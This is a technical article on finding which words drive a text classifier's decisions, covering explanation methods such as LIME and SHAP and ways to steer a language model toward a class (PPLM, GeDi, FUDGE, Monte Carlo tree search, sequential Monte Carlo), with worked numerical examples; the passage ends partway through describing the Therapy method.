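# Finding a text classifier's decision words by sampling text of each class from a language model

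## What a text classifier is and what it means for a word to decide

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort product reviews into positive and negative or news articles into sport and business. Developers usually train a classifier on labeled texts, using an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well. Nobody writes rules about words during this process, so anyone who wants to know which words the finished classifier relies on has to investigate it.

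Finding a classifier's decision words is worthwhile because a classifier can reach high accuracy for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back from training. But one prediction they examined relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

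Ribeiro and his co-authors could count "Posting" because they had the training data, but often the investigator has only the classifier. Chaffin and Delaunay (2023), in *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong*, list privacy, security and the size of some datasets among the reasons. Public models have the same problem. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, report more than 106,000 text-classification models on Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models. The one they picked for a case study came with no documentation, no description of its data and no explanation of what its two labels meant.

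How common this is depends on which models one counts. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 named a training dataset in their metadata. That figure probably overstates the problem, since few of those models had even one "like". *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) looked only at models with more than 100 downloads and found that 546 of 1,266 text classifiers, about 43%, declared no dataset. Both counts are rough, because a developer may describe the data in a paper but leave the metadata blank, and outsiders can't always access a dataset that is named.

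### Class probabilities and language models

Most classifiers compute a probability for every class before outputting a label. The class probability D(c|x) is the probability that the classifier under study assigns to class c for text x. If D(positive|x) is 0.62 for a review x and D(negative|x) is 0.38, the label is "positive". Class probabilities are more informative than labels because they can reveal the effect of an edit that leaves the label unchanged, such as one that lowers D(positive|x) from 0.62 to 0.55. Some classifiers give outside users only the label, and Du and colleagues worked under that restriction.

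An investigator without the training data still needs texts to run through the classifier, and a language model can supply them. A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive language model, the kind to which the GPT family belongs, works from left to right: given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text of T tokens then follows from the chain rule of probability:

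p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "loved" a probability of 0.01 after "I", and "it" a probability of 0.2 after "I loved". Then p("I loved it") is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.0001. To write a text, the model draws a token from its current distribution, appends it to the text and computes the next distribution, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end. Users generally give the model a prompt, a short opening passage that it continues.

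The language-model distribution p(x) measures only how plausible x is as a piece of writing. It does not depend on the classifier, and an ordinary sentence may have a high or low D(c|x) for any given class c.

### Logistic regression and tf-idf

In one simple kind of classifier, the role of each word is open to view. Logistic regression over words holds a number for every word in its vocabulary, the word's weight, together with a constant b. To score a text it multiplies each word's value in that text (its count, say) by the word's weight and adds everything up:

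z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The classifier then converts the score z into a probability with D(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For example, a film review classifier might have b = 0 and give "great" a weight of 2.0, "boring" a weight of −1.5 and every other word a weight of 0. The review "Great cast, boring plot" then scores 0.5, which gives D(positive|x) = 0.62. Without "boring" it scores 2.0, and the probability rises to 0.88. With more than two classes, the classifier has a separate set of weights for each.

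Sorting the words by weight and looking at both ends of the list shows what such a classifier has learned. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) did this for a logistic regression that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to one of the two main parties. The predictive words included an obvious candidate, "arbetslösa" (unemployed), and one that probably nobody would have guessed, "också" (also). The classifier was right about 77% of the time, while two people who tried the task on 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time. A true list of decision words can therefore look odd to a human reader, so an odd word is weak evidence that the method behind the list has failed.

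Logistic regression is also useful in research on explanation because its weights are visible. Researchers can train a logistic regression classifier, hide its weights and check whether an explanation method recovers them. A classifier used this way is called a glass-box classifier. Researchers can also fit a logistic regression to the outputs of a more complicated classifier and use its weights to explain that classifier. The logistic regression is then called a surrogate model, and how much researchers can learn from it depends on how well it imitates the original.

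Raw word counts make poor inputs because "the" outnumbers almost every other word in an English text. The usual remedy is tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a word's count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents of a collection. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) uses a version in which the factor for word j is log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_j is the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has 999 reviews, all of which contain "the" and nine of which contain "boring". The factor is log(1000/1000) + 1 = 1 for "the" and log(1000/10) + 1, or about 5.6, for "boring". A text with "the" three times and "boring" once, and no other words, gets the values 3 and 5.6. The last step scales these values so that their squares add up to one, giving 0.47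 for "the" and 0.88 for "boring".

This version of tf-idf shrinks the values of common words, but not to zero. In this example, "the" still has about half the value of "boring". The scaling also makes each word's value depend on the other words in the text. Deleting "boring" raises the value of "the" from 0.47 to 1. So if a classifier takes tf-idf values as input, the effect of deleting a word is not just its weight times its value, because the other words' contributions also change.

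### Decision words

A decision word is a word that changes the classifier's output when it is inserted, removed or replaced while the rest of the text stays the same. If x′ is the text x with one word altered, the effect on class c is D(c|x) − D(c|x′). For removing "boring" from the review above, that is 0.62 − 0.88 = −0.26. A stricter standard counts only changes that flip the label. Chaffin and Delaunay use this standard in one of their tests. They take the words that a method lists as important for a text's class, replace those that occur in the text with words listed for another class, and count the texts whose label flips.

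The effect of removing a word depends on what replaces it. With "boring" deleted the review gets 0.88, but with "great" in its place it gets 0.98. The effect also depends on the rest of the text. In a review that has "great" three times and "boring" once, deleting "boring" moves the probability from 0.989 to 0.998, less than one percentage point, compared with 26 in the shorter review. This happens even in logistic regression, where a word has the same weight in every text. In a neural network, "good" may raise the output in one sentence and lower it in another where it follows "not". So a claim that a word "decides" always applies to some range of texts and some kind of alteration, even if the person making it doesn't state them.

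Confusing influence with association is the more serious mistake. A word has influence if the word itself changes the output, whereas it is associated with a class if texts containing it tend to get that class. If reviewers who mention the soundtrack also tend to write "great", the film-review classifier will label most reviews containing "soundtrack" positive, but replacing "soundtrack" with "screenplay" does not change its output.

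An explanation should leave out "soundtrack". *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical study of an explanation method called Anchors, treats it as a natural requirement that explanations exclude words the model does not depend on. A procedure that collects labelled texts and counts the words in each class can still pick out "soundtrack", because it measures association. Inferring influence from these counts requires a further argument.

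The training data would not settle the matter either, because a model does not necessarily use the terms that stand out in its training data, as Chaffin and Delaunay point out. The statistics on "Posting" show only that the atheism classifier could have learned to use the word, so Ribeiro and his co-authors had to examine the classifier's predictions to show that it did.

### Local and global explanation

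A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, for example by deleting "boring" from a review and measuring how the probability changes. A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour over many inputs. One common form, which Saynova and colleagues call a class explanation, describes the classifier with respect to one class, for instance by listing the words that lead to it. A good explanation of one kind need not be a good explanation of the other. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can be important globally but irrelevant in a given text, or the reverse.

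Neural classifiers have no list of word weights to read, so researchers often build a global explanation by combining explanations of individual predictions. The result then depends partly on choices that have little to do with the classifier. Saynova and colleagues explained a neural classifier's predictions on Swedish speeches, pooled the important words for the Moderate party and kept the 1,456 that occurred in more than two speeches. They ranked these words by average importance per occurrence, which put "vänsterregering" (left-wing government) first, and by the main direction in which their pretrained word vectors differ, which put "utgiftsområde" (expenditure area) first. The top five words in the two rankings had no overlap.

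For the local explanations themselves, the two most widely used methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". *Model-agnostic* means that it needs only the classifier's outputs. To explain the classification of a text, LIME makes altered copies of it, 5,000 by default. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete and which ones, removes every occurrence of them, and records the classifier's probability for the remaining text. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the recorded probability from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that lost few words. The coefficients of that model are the explanation. *LimeOut* (2020) gives the example of a product review that praises the easy set-up and complains about missing instructions. The classifier gives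 the review a 0.68 probability of being positive, and LIME lists the review's words, each with a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear classifier and enough copies, LIME's coefficient for a word comes close to the word's true weight times its tf-idf value, as one would hope. They also found a weakness in the setting that controls how quickly a copy's weight falls as words are removed. They know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their experiments the coefficient of "came" was negative at one value and positive at the default.

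SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players, the Shapley value. The words of the text are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. If F is the set of words in the text and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, word i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

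where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other words. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the words in which exactly those in S come before word i, so φᵢ is the word's average contribution when the words arrive in random order. In the film-review classifier the output is 0.50 with neither word present, 0.88 with "great" alone, 0.18 with "boring" alone and 0.62 with both. "Great" adds 0.38 if it arrives first and 0.44 if it arrives second, so it receives 0.41. "Boring" receives −0.29 in the same way. Starting from 0.50, the two contributions add up to the actual output of 0.62, and SHAP guarantees this for every text.

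The example deletes absent words, whereas Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the output over what might have stood in their place. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical, since a text with 30 distinct words has more than a billion subsets, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression much like LIME's can do this if the weights on the altered copies follow a particular formula.

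LIME and SHAP both need a text to start from, and a person with a classifier and no training data may not have a suitable one. Chaffin and Delaunay's method, Therapy, uses the classifier to steer a language model toward one class and looks for decision words in the steered texts. A simpler procedure lets the language model write freely, then has the classifier label these unsteered texts. The argument for LIME and SHAP supports starting from real texts, even if they have to come from somewhere other than the training data. Instead of listing words, Du and colleagues generate sentences that the classifier assigns to a label and describe in a short phrase what those sentences mean.

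## How a classifier can steer a language model toward one class

Steering combines the language model's probability p(x) for a text x with the classifier's probability D(c|x) that the text belongs to class c. Both should be high for a steered text, because the investigator wants texts that someone might plausibly write and that the classifier under study assigns to class c.

### The class-conditional distribution

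Imagine a procedure with two steps. The language model writes a text x, which happens with probability p(x). The classifier then draws a label at random according to its class probabilities, so the label is c with probability D(c|x). The chance of getting x together with the label c is therefore p(x)·D(c|x). Someone who repeats this many times and keeps only the texts with label c has, by Bayes' rule, a sample from

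p(x|c) = p(x) · D(c|x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x′) · D(c|x′)

where the sum runs over all possible texts x′. This is the class-conditional distribution. Since Z is the same for every x, researchers usually write p(x|c) ∝ p(x)·D(c|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a language model can write only four reviews, all of which begin "The film was". It continues with "not" 40% of the time and with "very" 60% of the time. After "not" it writes "boring" with probability 0.7 and "good" with probability 0.3, and after "very" it writes either word with probability 0.5. With some invented class probabilities, the distribution for the positive class works out like this:

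| Review | p(x) | D(positive\|x) | Product | p(x\|positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was not boring | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.224 | 0.42 |
| The film was not good | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| The film was very boring | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| The film was very good | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.53 |

Z is the sum of the products, 0.536. The word "boring" occurs in 58% of the unsteered reviews. It still occurs in about 45% of the positive ones because the classifier rates "not boring" highly.

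For a real language model nobody could write out this table. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. The product p(x)·D(c|x) is easy to compute for any one text, and Z is not hard to estimate, since it is just the average class probability of unsteered texts. The difficulty is that the language model writes one token at a time, while the class probability that matters belongs to the finished text. To draw from the class-conditional distribution token by token, a program would have to give each candidate for the next token a probability

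p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, c) ∝ p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) · V(x₁, …, x_t)

Here V is the expected final class probability, the average of D(c|x) over all the ways the language model might finish the text, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, V is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59 after "not" and 0.50 after "very". Multiplying these values by the language model's original probabilities for the two words, 0.4 and 0.6, and rescaling raises the probability of "not" from 0.40 to 0.44. With a real model, computing V exactly would require summing over every possible ending for every candidate token at every step. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) notes more generally that targets of this kind typically lack the token-by-token structure that makes ordinary sampling easy.

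The imagined two-step procedure, called rejection sampling, samples exactly from the target. But it requires an average of 1/Z unsteered texts for each one it keeps, or 1,000 texts if Z is 0.001. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) give this inefficiency as a reason to steer instead. Steering methods differ mainly in what they substitute for V.

### Choosing among finished texts

Reranking does not need V. The language model writes a batch of complete texts, the classifier scores them all, and the program keeps one with a high score. This requires only the classifier's outputs, and the classifier never has to judge an unfinished text. However, the program can only choose from what the language model wrote. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) compared single samples from GPT-2 with reranked ones. Human annotators found the requested sentiment in 19.3%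 of single samples and 41.5% of reranked ones. When the request was a topic such as space or religion, reranking raised the share only from 11.1% to 15.8%. The researchers attribute the larger gain for sentiment to GPT-2 writing, say, a negative sentence fairly often without any steering.

The rule for picking a text from the batch also matters. In the four-review example, picking the text with the highest class probability from a batch of ten gives "The film was very good" about 97% of the time, although its probability under the class-conditional distribution is only 53%. Picking at random instead, with each text's chance proportional to D(c|x), is a form of importance sampling, and its results approach the class-conditional distribution as the batch grows. *PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2021) tried both rules alongside its own method.

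### Changing the hidden states

Dathathri and colleagues proposed a method, PPLM, that intervenes while the language model is writing. A language model stores a set of internal numbers for the tokens so far, its hidden states, and uses them to predict the next token. PPLM computes the gradient of the class probability with respect to these numbers, which is the direction of change that raises the class probability fastest, and moves the hidden states a little way along it:

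ΔH ← ΔH + s · g / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log D(c | H + ΔH)

H stands for the stored states, ΔH for the accumulated change, s for the step size and γ for a constant that controls how strongly the program rescales the gradient. After 3 to 10 such steps, the language model computes its next-token probabilities from H + ΔH, and the program draws the next token from them.

On their own, these steps soon produce nonsense that the classifier assigns to the target class. PPLM guards against this in two ways. It includes a penalty in the gradient that discourages next-token probabilities from moving far from the original ones. Before sampling each token, it also raises the modified and original probabilities to powers such as 0.9 and 0.1, respectively, and multiplies the results.

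On sentiment, PPLM with one sample per prompt reached 39.6%, about the same as reranking alone, and combining the two reached 73.7%. Annotators rated PPLM's texts less fluent than unsteered GPT-2's, at 2.79 out of 5 without reranking and 3.29 with it, compared with 3.54 for GPT-2.

PPLM is awkward for studying somebody else's classifier because it needs gradients from the classifier back to the language model. The sentiment classifier that Dathathri and colleagues used could provide them because it was a single layer on top of GPT-2's own internal representations, but a classifier that takes in text and returns probabilities does not.

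### Reweighting each next token

Another family of methods doesn't change the language model's internals, but multiplies its next-token probabilities by a score for each candidate. The obvious score is D(c|x₁, …, x_t), the class probability of the text so far with the candidate appended. But this number can be far from V. Suppose the classifier gives "The film was not" a 0.2 probability of being positive, perhaps because "not" was more common in the negative reviews it was trained on, and gives "The film was very" 0.5. Reweighting then lowers the probability of "not" from 0.4 to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.30) = 0.21, when it should have raised it to 0.44.

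Chaffin and colleagues argue that classifier scores become meaningful only as a text grows, and may be reliable only when it is nearly complete. An early mistake also harms the rest of the text, because the model has to continue from it. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) describes a related failure in a system whose classifier distinguishes human from machine writing. Sometimes every available continuation scores badly, and a program that writes strictly from left to right cannot go back.

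Cost is a further problem. An ordinary classifier that reads from left to right has to process every candidate token separately, which means tens of thousands of runs for each token written. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, reduced this to two. Their classifier is a small language model that takes the class as an extra input, so it can compute next-token probabilities for a positive text and for a negative one. Bayes' rule turns these into class probabilities for all candidates at once:

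P(c | x₁, …, x_t) = P(c) · P(x₁, …, x_t | c) / Σ P(c′) · P(x₁, …, x_t | c′)

where the sum runs over the desired class and its opposite. If the small model gives "superb" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a positive review and 0.002 as the first word of a negative one, and the classes are equally common, "superb" gets a class probability of 0.02/0.022, or 0.91. "Film" might have a probability of 0.05 in both, which gives it 0.5, so being typical of reviews earns a word nothing. With GeDi as the guide, the largest version of GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 seconds unguided and 3.116 seconds under PPLM.

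In principle, GeDi's score accounts for the rest of the text, because a language model's probability for an opening is the total probability of all the texts that begin that way. But the small model's probabilities cover texts like those it learned from, which were movie reviews in the sentiment experiments, and the language model being steered may continue quite differently. Krause and colleagues also raise the class probability to a power ω greater than 1 to strengthen the effect. With ω = 2, a token whose class probability is three times another's gets nine times the boost, so such words are more common in GeDi's texts than in the class-conditional distribution. Using GeDi to study a classifier would first require training a class-conditional language model to imitate that classifier, and the texts would then reflect the imitation rather than the classifier itself.

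FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains a predictor to estimate V directly. Every opening of a labelled text becomes a training example with the label of the whole text, so the predictor learns to guess the finished text's label from its opening. In one test, a language model steered by FUDGE had to complete a Shakespearean couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". It could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

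Yang and Klein also used FUDGE and PPLM to generate 420 texts each across seven given topics. In side-by-side comparisons, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the whole set, and PPLM took a few hours.

FUDGE would draw exactly from the class-conditional distribution if the predictor were perfect and every token were available at each step. In practice, the predictor makes errors, and FUDGE considers only the 200 tokens that the language model ranks highest, to save time. This limit is sensible for generating good text, but it could exclude a decision word like "Posting" if the language model would seldom write it at that point.

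### Looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search

Instead of training a predictor, a program can try out continuations and see how they score. PPL-MCTS, the method that Chaffin and colleagues introduced, does this with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm familiar from programs that play chess and Go. Therapy also steers by Monte Carlo tree search. The possible texts form a tree with the prompt at its root. Each node is an unfinished text, and its children are the same text with one more token. Before choosing a token, the program repeats four steps:

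1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the program moves from a node to one of its children, again and again, until it reaches a node whose children it has not yet created.
2. *Expansion.* The language model computes next-token probabilities for that node, and the program adds the children.
3. *Simulation, or roll-out.* The program draws one of the new children and lets the language model continue from there to the end of the text. The classifier scores the result.
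4. *Backpropagation.* The program adds the score to the running total of every node on the path back to the root, so each node has an average over all the simulations that passed through it.

In the selection step, the program moves to the child i with the highest value of a formula called PUCT:

PUCT(i) = s_i / n_i + c_puct · p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) · √N / (1 + n_i)

Here s_i is the child's total score, n_i the number of simulations that have passed through it, and N the number that have passed through its parent. The first term is the average score so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by the constant c_puct, for children to which the language model assigns a high probability and which the program has seldom visited.

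In an example with c_puct = 3 and N = 10, child A has a total score of 2.4 over 4 visits, and the language model gives it a probability of 0.1. Its value is 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.16 / 5, or about 0.79. Child B has scored 0.3 on its only visit, and its probability is 0.4. Its value is 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 × 3.16 / 2, or about 2.20. So the program explores B, although A has the better average. B's bonus shrinks with every visit, and if its average settles at around 0.25, A has the higher value after B's eighth visit.

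When the simulation budget runs out, the program chooses the root's most visited child as the next token and starts again from there. Therapy instead chooses the child with the highest score.

The advantage over simple reweighting is that the scores come from finished texts. But roll-outs take a lot of computation, and according to *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022), the score of a single random continuation is likely to vary a lot. Many programs therefore skip the roll-out and have the classifier score the unfinished text at the node, which loses part of that advantage. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023) criticise earlier tree searches for scoring partial texts differently in training and in use. Their own search uses a network that is already trained to estimate the value of unfinished texts, a by-product of a common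 method of fine-tuning language models.

### How well PPL-MCTS worked

Chaffin and colleagues presented their tests at a conference in 2022. Their models are small by today's standards. They used three datasets: 4 million Amazon reviews in English, 6,000 Amazon reviews in French and 20,000 tweets labelled by emotion. They used half of each dataset to train the steering classifier and to adapt a small GPT-2 to the style of the texts. They used the other half to train a separate classifier and a separate language model to evaluate the generated text. Someone without the training data could not adapt the language model this way, so it would have to write reviews or tweets without that adaptation.

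Each method wrote 900 texts, and PPL-MCTS ran 50 simulations for every token. Accuracy is the share of texts that the judging classifier put in the intended class. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap with one another, so a lower number means more variety. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the judging language model found the texts. The main results for the English reviews were:

| Method | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
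|---|---|---|---|
| PPL-MCTS | 0.97 | 0.63 | 5.69 |
| GeDi | 0.96 | 0.60 | 5.16 |
| PPLM | 0.89 | 0.66 | 2.84 |
| Sample 50 texts, keep the highest-scoring | 0.99 | 0.17 | 16.5 |
| Sample 50 texts, draw one in proportion to its score | 0.88 | 0.17 | 16.3 |

On the English reviews, PPL-MCTS was about as accurate as GeDi, which requires a specially trained guide. GeDi was somewhat more accurate on the tweets (0.88 against 0.84) and the French reviews (0.94 against 0.89). Sampling 50 texts and keeping the best had the highest accuracy on the English reviews and produced far more varied text than PPL-MCTS.

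Chaffin and colleagues treat the high perplexity of these sampled texts as a warning that they may be very unlike the language model's normal output. But a perplexity of about 16 may simply be normal for this small GPT-2 when it samples freely. Drawing in proportion to the score (the last row of the table) should alter the model's writing only slightly in a task with two classes, yet perplexity was still 16.3. If so, the lower figure for PPL-MCTS comes from the search tending to select predictable tokens.

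Readers preferred the predictable texts. Three French-speaking colleagues of the researchers rated 50 French reviews from each of four methods, in shuffled order, on a scale from 1 to 5. GeDi averaged 4.46 for how well the text matched the intended polarity, PPL-MCTS 4.43, sampling and keeping the best 4.00, and PPLM 3.74. For readability, GeDi averaged 4.19, PPL-MCTS 4.05, PPLM 3.12, and sampling and keeping the best 2.83. The researchers suspect that raters found it hard to tell whether a badly written review was positive, and often gave it a middling polarity score.

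In their main tests, Chaffin and colleagues used roll-outs only for the tweets, because roll-outs on long texts take so much computation. For both sets of reviews, the classifier scored unfinished texts, so those results did not depend on looking ahead. They tested roll-outs separately on the French reviews, with continuations of 0, 3, 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Five tokens were enough to match GeDi, and ten raised accuracy to 0.95, from 0.89 with none. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off, while Self-BLEU and perplexity hardly changed. A short look ahead seems to remove much of the error that comes from judging unfinished reviews. Other kinds of text may well need a different number of tokens, for instance texts whose class becomes clear only at the end.

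### Why the search does not sample from the target

Chaffin and colleagues describe their goal as finding the text that maximises p(x|c). That is reasonable for someone who needs one good positive review, but an investigator who uses word counts to estimate how common a word is in the class-conditional distribution needs texts sampled from that distribution. PPL-MCTS departs from such sampling in three ways.

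First, the score that the search tries to raise leaves out the language model's probability. Chaffin and colleagues define it with an adjustable exponent α:

score(x) = D(c|x)^α · p(x)^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the formula would rank texts exactly as the class-conditional distribution does. The researchers set α to 1, which leaves only D(c|x). They point out that p(x) still has an influence through the bonus in PUCT, and that the texts are well written as a result. But the bonus affects where the search looks, and it fades as visits accumulate. Intermediate values of α are also hard to use. When the researchers varied α on the English reviews, sampling texts and keeping the best, only values between 0.98 and 1 made any difference. This is because a text of 98 tokens with a perplexity of 5.69 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁴, and differences in class probability barely matter at that scale.

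Second, the program picks the most visited token instead of drawing one at random. In the four-review example, a search with enough simulations would write "The film was very good" every time. "Boring", which should appear in 45% of the positive texts, would never appear. Different prompts and random roll-outs add some variety, but neither makes a word appear as often as it should. Picking the highest-scored token doesn't help either, because it still isn't a random draw. *Generative Cooperative Networks* describes a variant that draws tokens in proportion to their visits. This would produce more varied texts, but the PUCT formula determines how many visits each token gets, and nothing in it makes these numbers match p(x|c).

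Third, the program discourages repetition. Early versions of PPL-MCTS tended to repeat themselves, so Chaffin and colleagues adopted a penalty of 1.2 from earlier work. A language model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the penalty divides the raw score of any token that has already occurred. A score of 6 becomes 5, which divides the token's odds relative to an unused token by about 2.7. A review that would have contained "great" three times may now contain it once, along with "awesome" or "superb". The penalty applies equally to "the" and "and", and to words from the prompt. Counting how many texts contain a word, instead of its total occurrences, reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, since the substitutes are counted too.

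A better estimate of V would not make searching equivalent to sampling. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that even with perfect values, always taking the best token does not yield samples from the target distribution.

### Sampling in proportion to the target

Sequential Monte Carlo is a family of sampling methods. The program extends a group of texts in parallel, one token at a time. After each token it weights every unfinished text, then redraws the group at random in proportion to the weights, so promising texts are likely to have several copies and poor ones tend to disappear. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied this to constraints on what language models write, such as rules of syntax. By their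 account, it takes close to the same amount of computation as beam search, a standard way of looking for high-probability text. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) continued this work.

A class probability that only the finished text can supply makes the weighting harder, because the unfinished texts give the program nothing to go by. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate V for any opening, and call the estimate a twist function, ψ. If the program draws each token from a distribution q, which may be the language model's own or an improved one, the weight after token t is

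w_t = [p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})] · [ψ(x₁, …, x_t) / ψ(x₁, …, x_{t−1})]

At the last token, the true class probability D(c|x) takes the place of ψ in the numerator.

In the four-review example, let q be the language model's own distribution. Of ten texts, about four continue with "not" and six with "very". The perfect twists are 0.59 for "not" and 0.50 for "very", so after the redraw "not" has the correct expected share, 4 × 0.59 / (4 × 0.59 + 6 × 0.50) = 0.44. Suppose instead that the twist for "not" is a poor estimate, 0.2. Its share after the redraw drops to about 0.21, as it did under simple reweighting. But when the texts are complete, the program weights each one by its true class probability divided by its twist. The texts with "not" then have an average weight of 2.95 and those with "very" an average of 1.00, which brings the share of "not" back to 0.44. With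 bad twists, the program has to grow more texts to get a reliable sample, but it still samples from the same distribution.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments is very close to what a study of decision words would need. They used a medium-sized GPT-2, the prompt "I bought this" and a classifier of Amazon reviews, with p(x)·D(one star|x) as the target. They measured how far each method's texts were from this target by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence has two versions, depending on which distribution supplies the texts for the comparison. Their own method of training twists gave 0.55 and 0.47. Twists trained as in FUDGE gave 1.01 and 0.77, and fine-tuning the language model with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, gave 1.04 and 0.87. These figures are for single draws guided by the twists, before any reweighting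 of a group.

Another experiment aimed to sample children's stories that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories are so rare that rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one. Drawing complete stories from the unguided language model and weighting them afterwards generally failed to find any. The program came close to exact sampling when trained twists guided the redraws, and it needed far fewer stories when the twists also guided the choice of tokens.

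Some constraints, such as the rules of a programming language, can be checked at every token. The usual approach checks all possible tokens before each draw and removes the forbidden ones, which is slow and produces texts in the wrong proportions. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) addresses both problems. Suppose a rule forbids "good" in the four-review example. Removing that word leaves 40% "not boring" and 60% "very boring". But the language model gives these texts probabilities of 0.28 and 0.30, so the correct shares are 48% and 52%. To restore them, each text is weighted by the total probability of the allowed tokens before the forbidden ones were removed, which is 0.7 after "not" and 0.5 after "very". Lipkin and LeBrun compute weights of this kind with a sampler that checks far fewer tokens. They tested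 it on tasks with firm rules, such as writing database queries and structured data. A classifier that returns a probability for a whole review can't be used to check single tokens in this way.

Much of the 2026 work on this problem looks for ways to avoid training an extra network. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) builds a reward directly into the sampling target and needs no training. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* also uses sequential Monte Carlo for targets that include a reward. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies twists to masked diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in instead of writing from left to right. It reports the same basic obstacle, that ordinary sequential Monte Carlo gets no guidance during generation when only the finished text has a score.

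*When are likely answers right?* (2026) studies a different target, one that exaggerates the language model's own preferences. It shows that a step of twisted sequential Monte Carlo is exact if the program computes the ideal twist exactly and draws from the full set of candidate tokens. The practical method it analyses instead estimates the twist from sampled continuations and considers only the top candidates.

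An investigator who can see only a classifier's outputs could do the same by taking the leading candidates for each next token, having the language model finish the text several times from each, and averaging the class probabilities for each candidate. With 20 candidates, 8 endings for each and a text of 100 tokens, one text requires 16,000 runs of the classifier. The final weights can correct for poor averages but not for the cut to 20 candidates, because a word that the program never proposes appears in none of the texts being weighted.

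## The case for reading decision words from steered texts

Therapy turns steered texts into a list of weighted words. The method was presented in English at a workshop in December 2023, six months after a French version. Its name compares the language model to a therapist who questions a patient, the classifier, and may discover pathological behaviour, meaning biases. Chaffin and Delaunay, who presented the method, describe it as the first explanation method for text that is global, works with any type of classifier and needs no input data.

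### From classifier to word list

An investigator first chooses a language model, which determines what kind of text the explanation covers. Chaffin and Delaunay recommend a model close to the texts the classifier will process in use, although a general one can show how the classifier behaves on generic text. Their experiments use OPT-125m, a general-purpose model with only 125 million parameters. They did not adapt it to reviews or news, because they wanted to show that the method works without a specialised model.

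PPL-MCTS then steers the language model toward each class in turn. It uses the classifier only as a function that takes a text and returns a class probability. The researchers kept the number of simulations, the repetition penalty and the exponent α from the original PPL-MCTS tests. To encourage exploration, they set the exploration constant c_puct to 5 and the temperature to 1.2. The program divides the language model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about seven times as likely.

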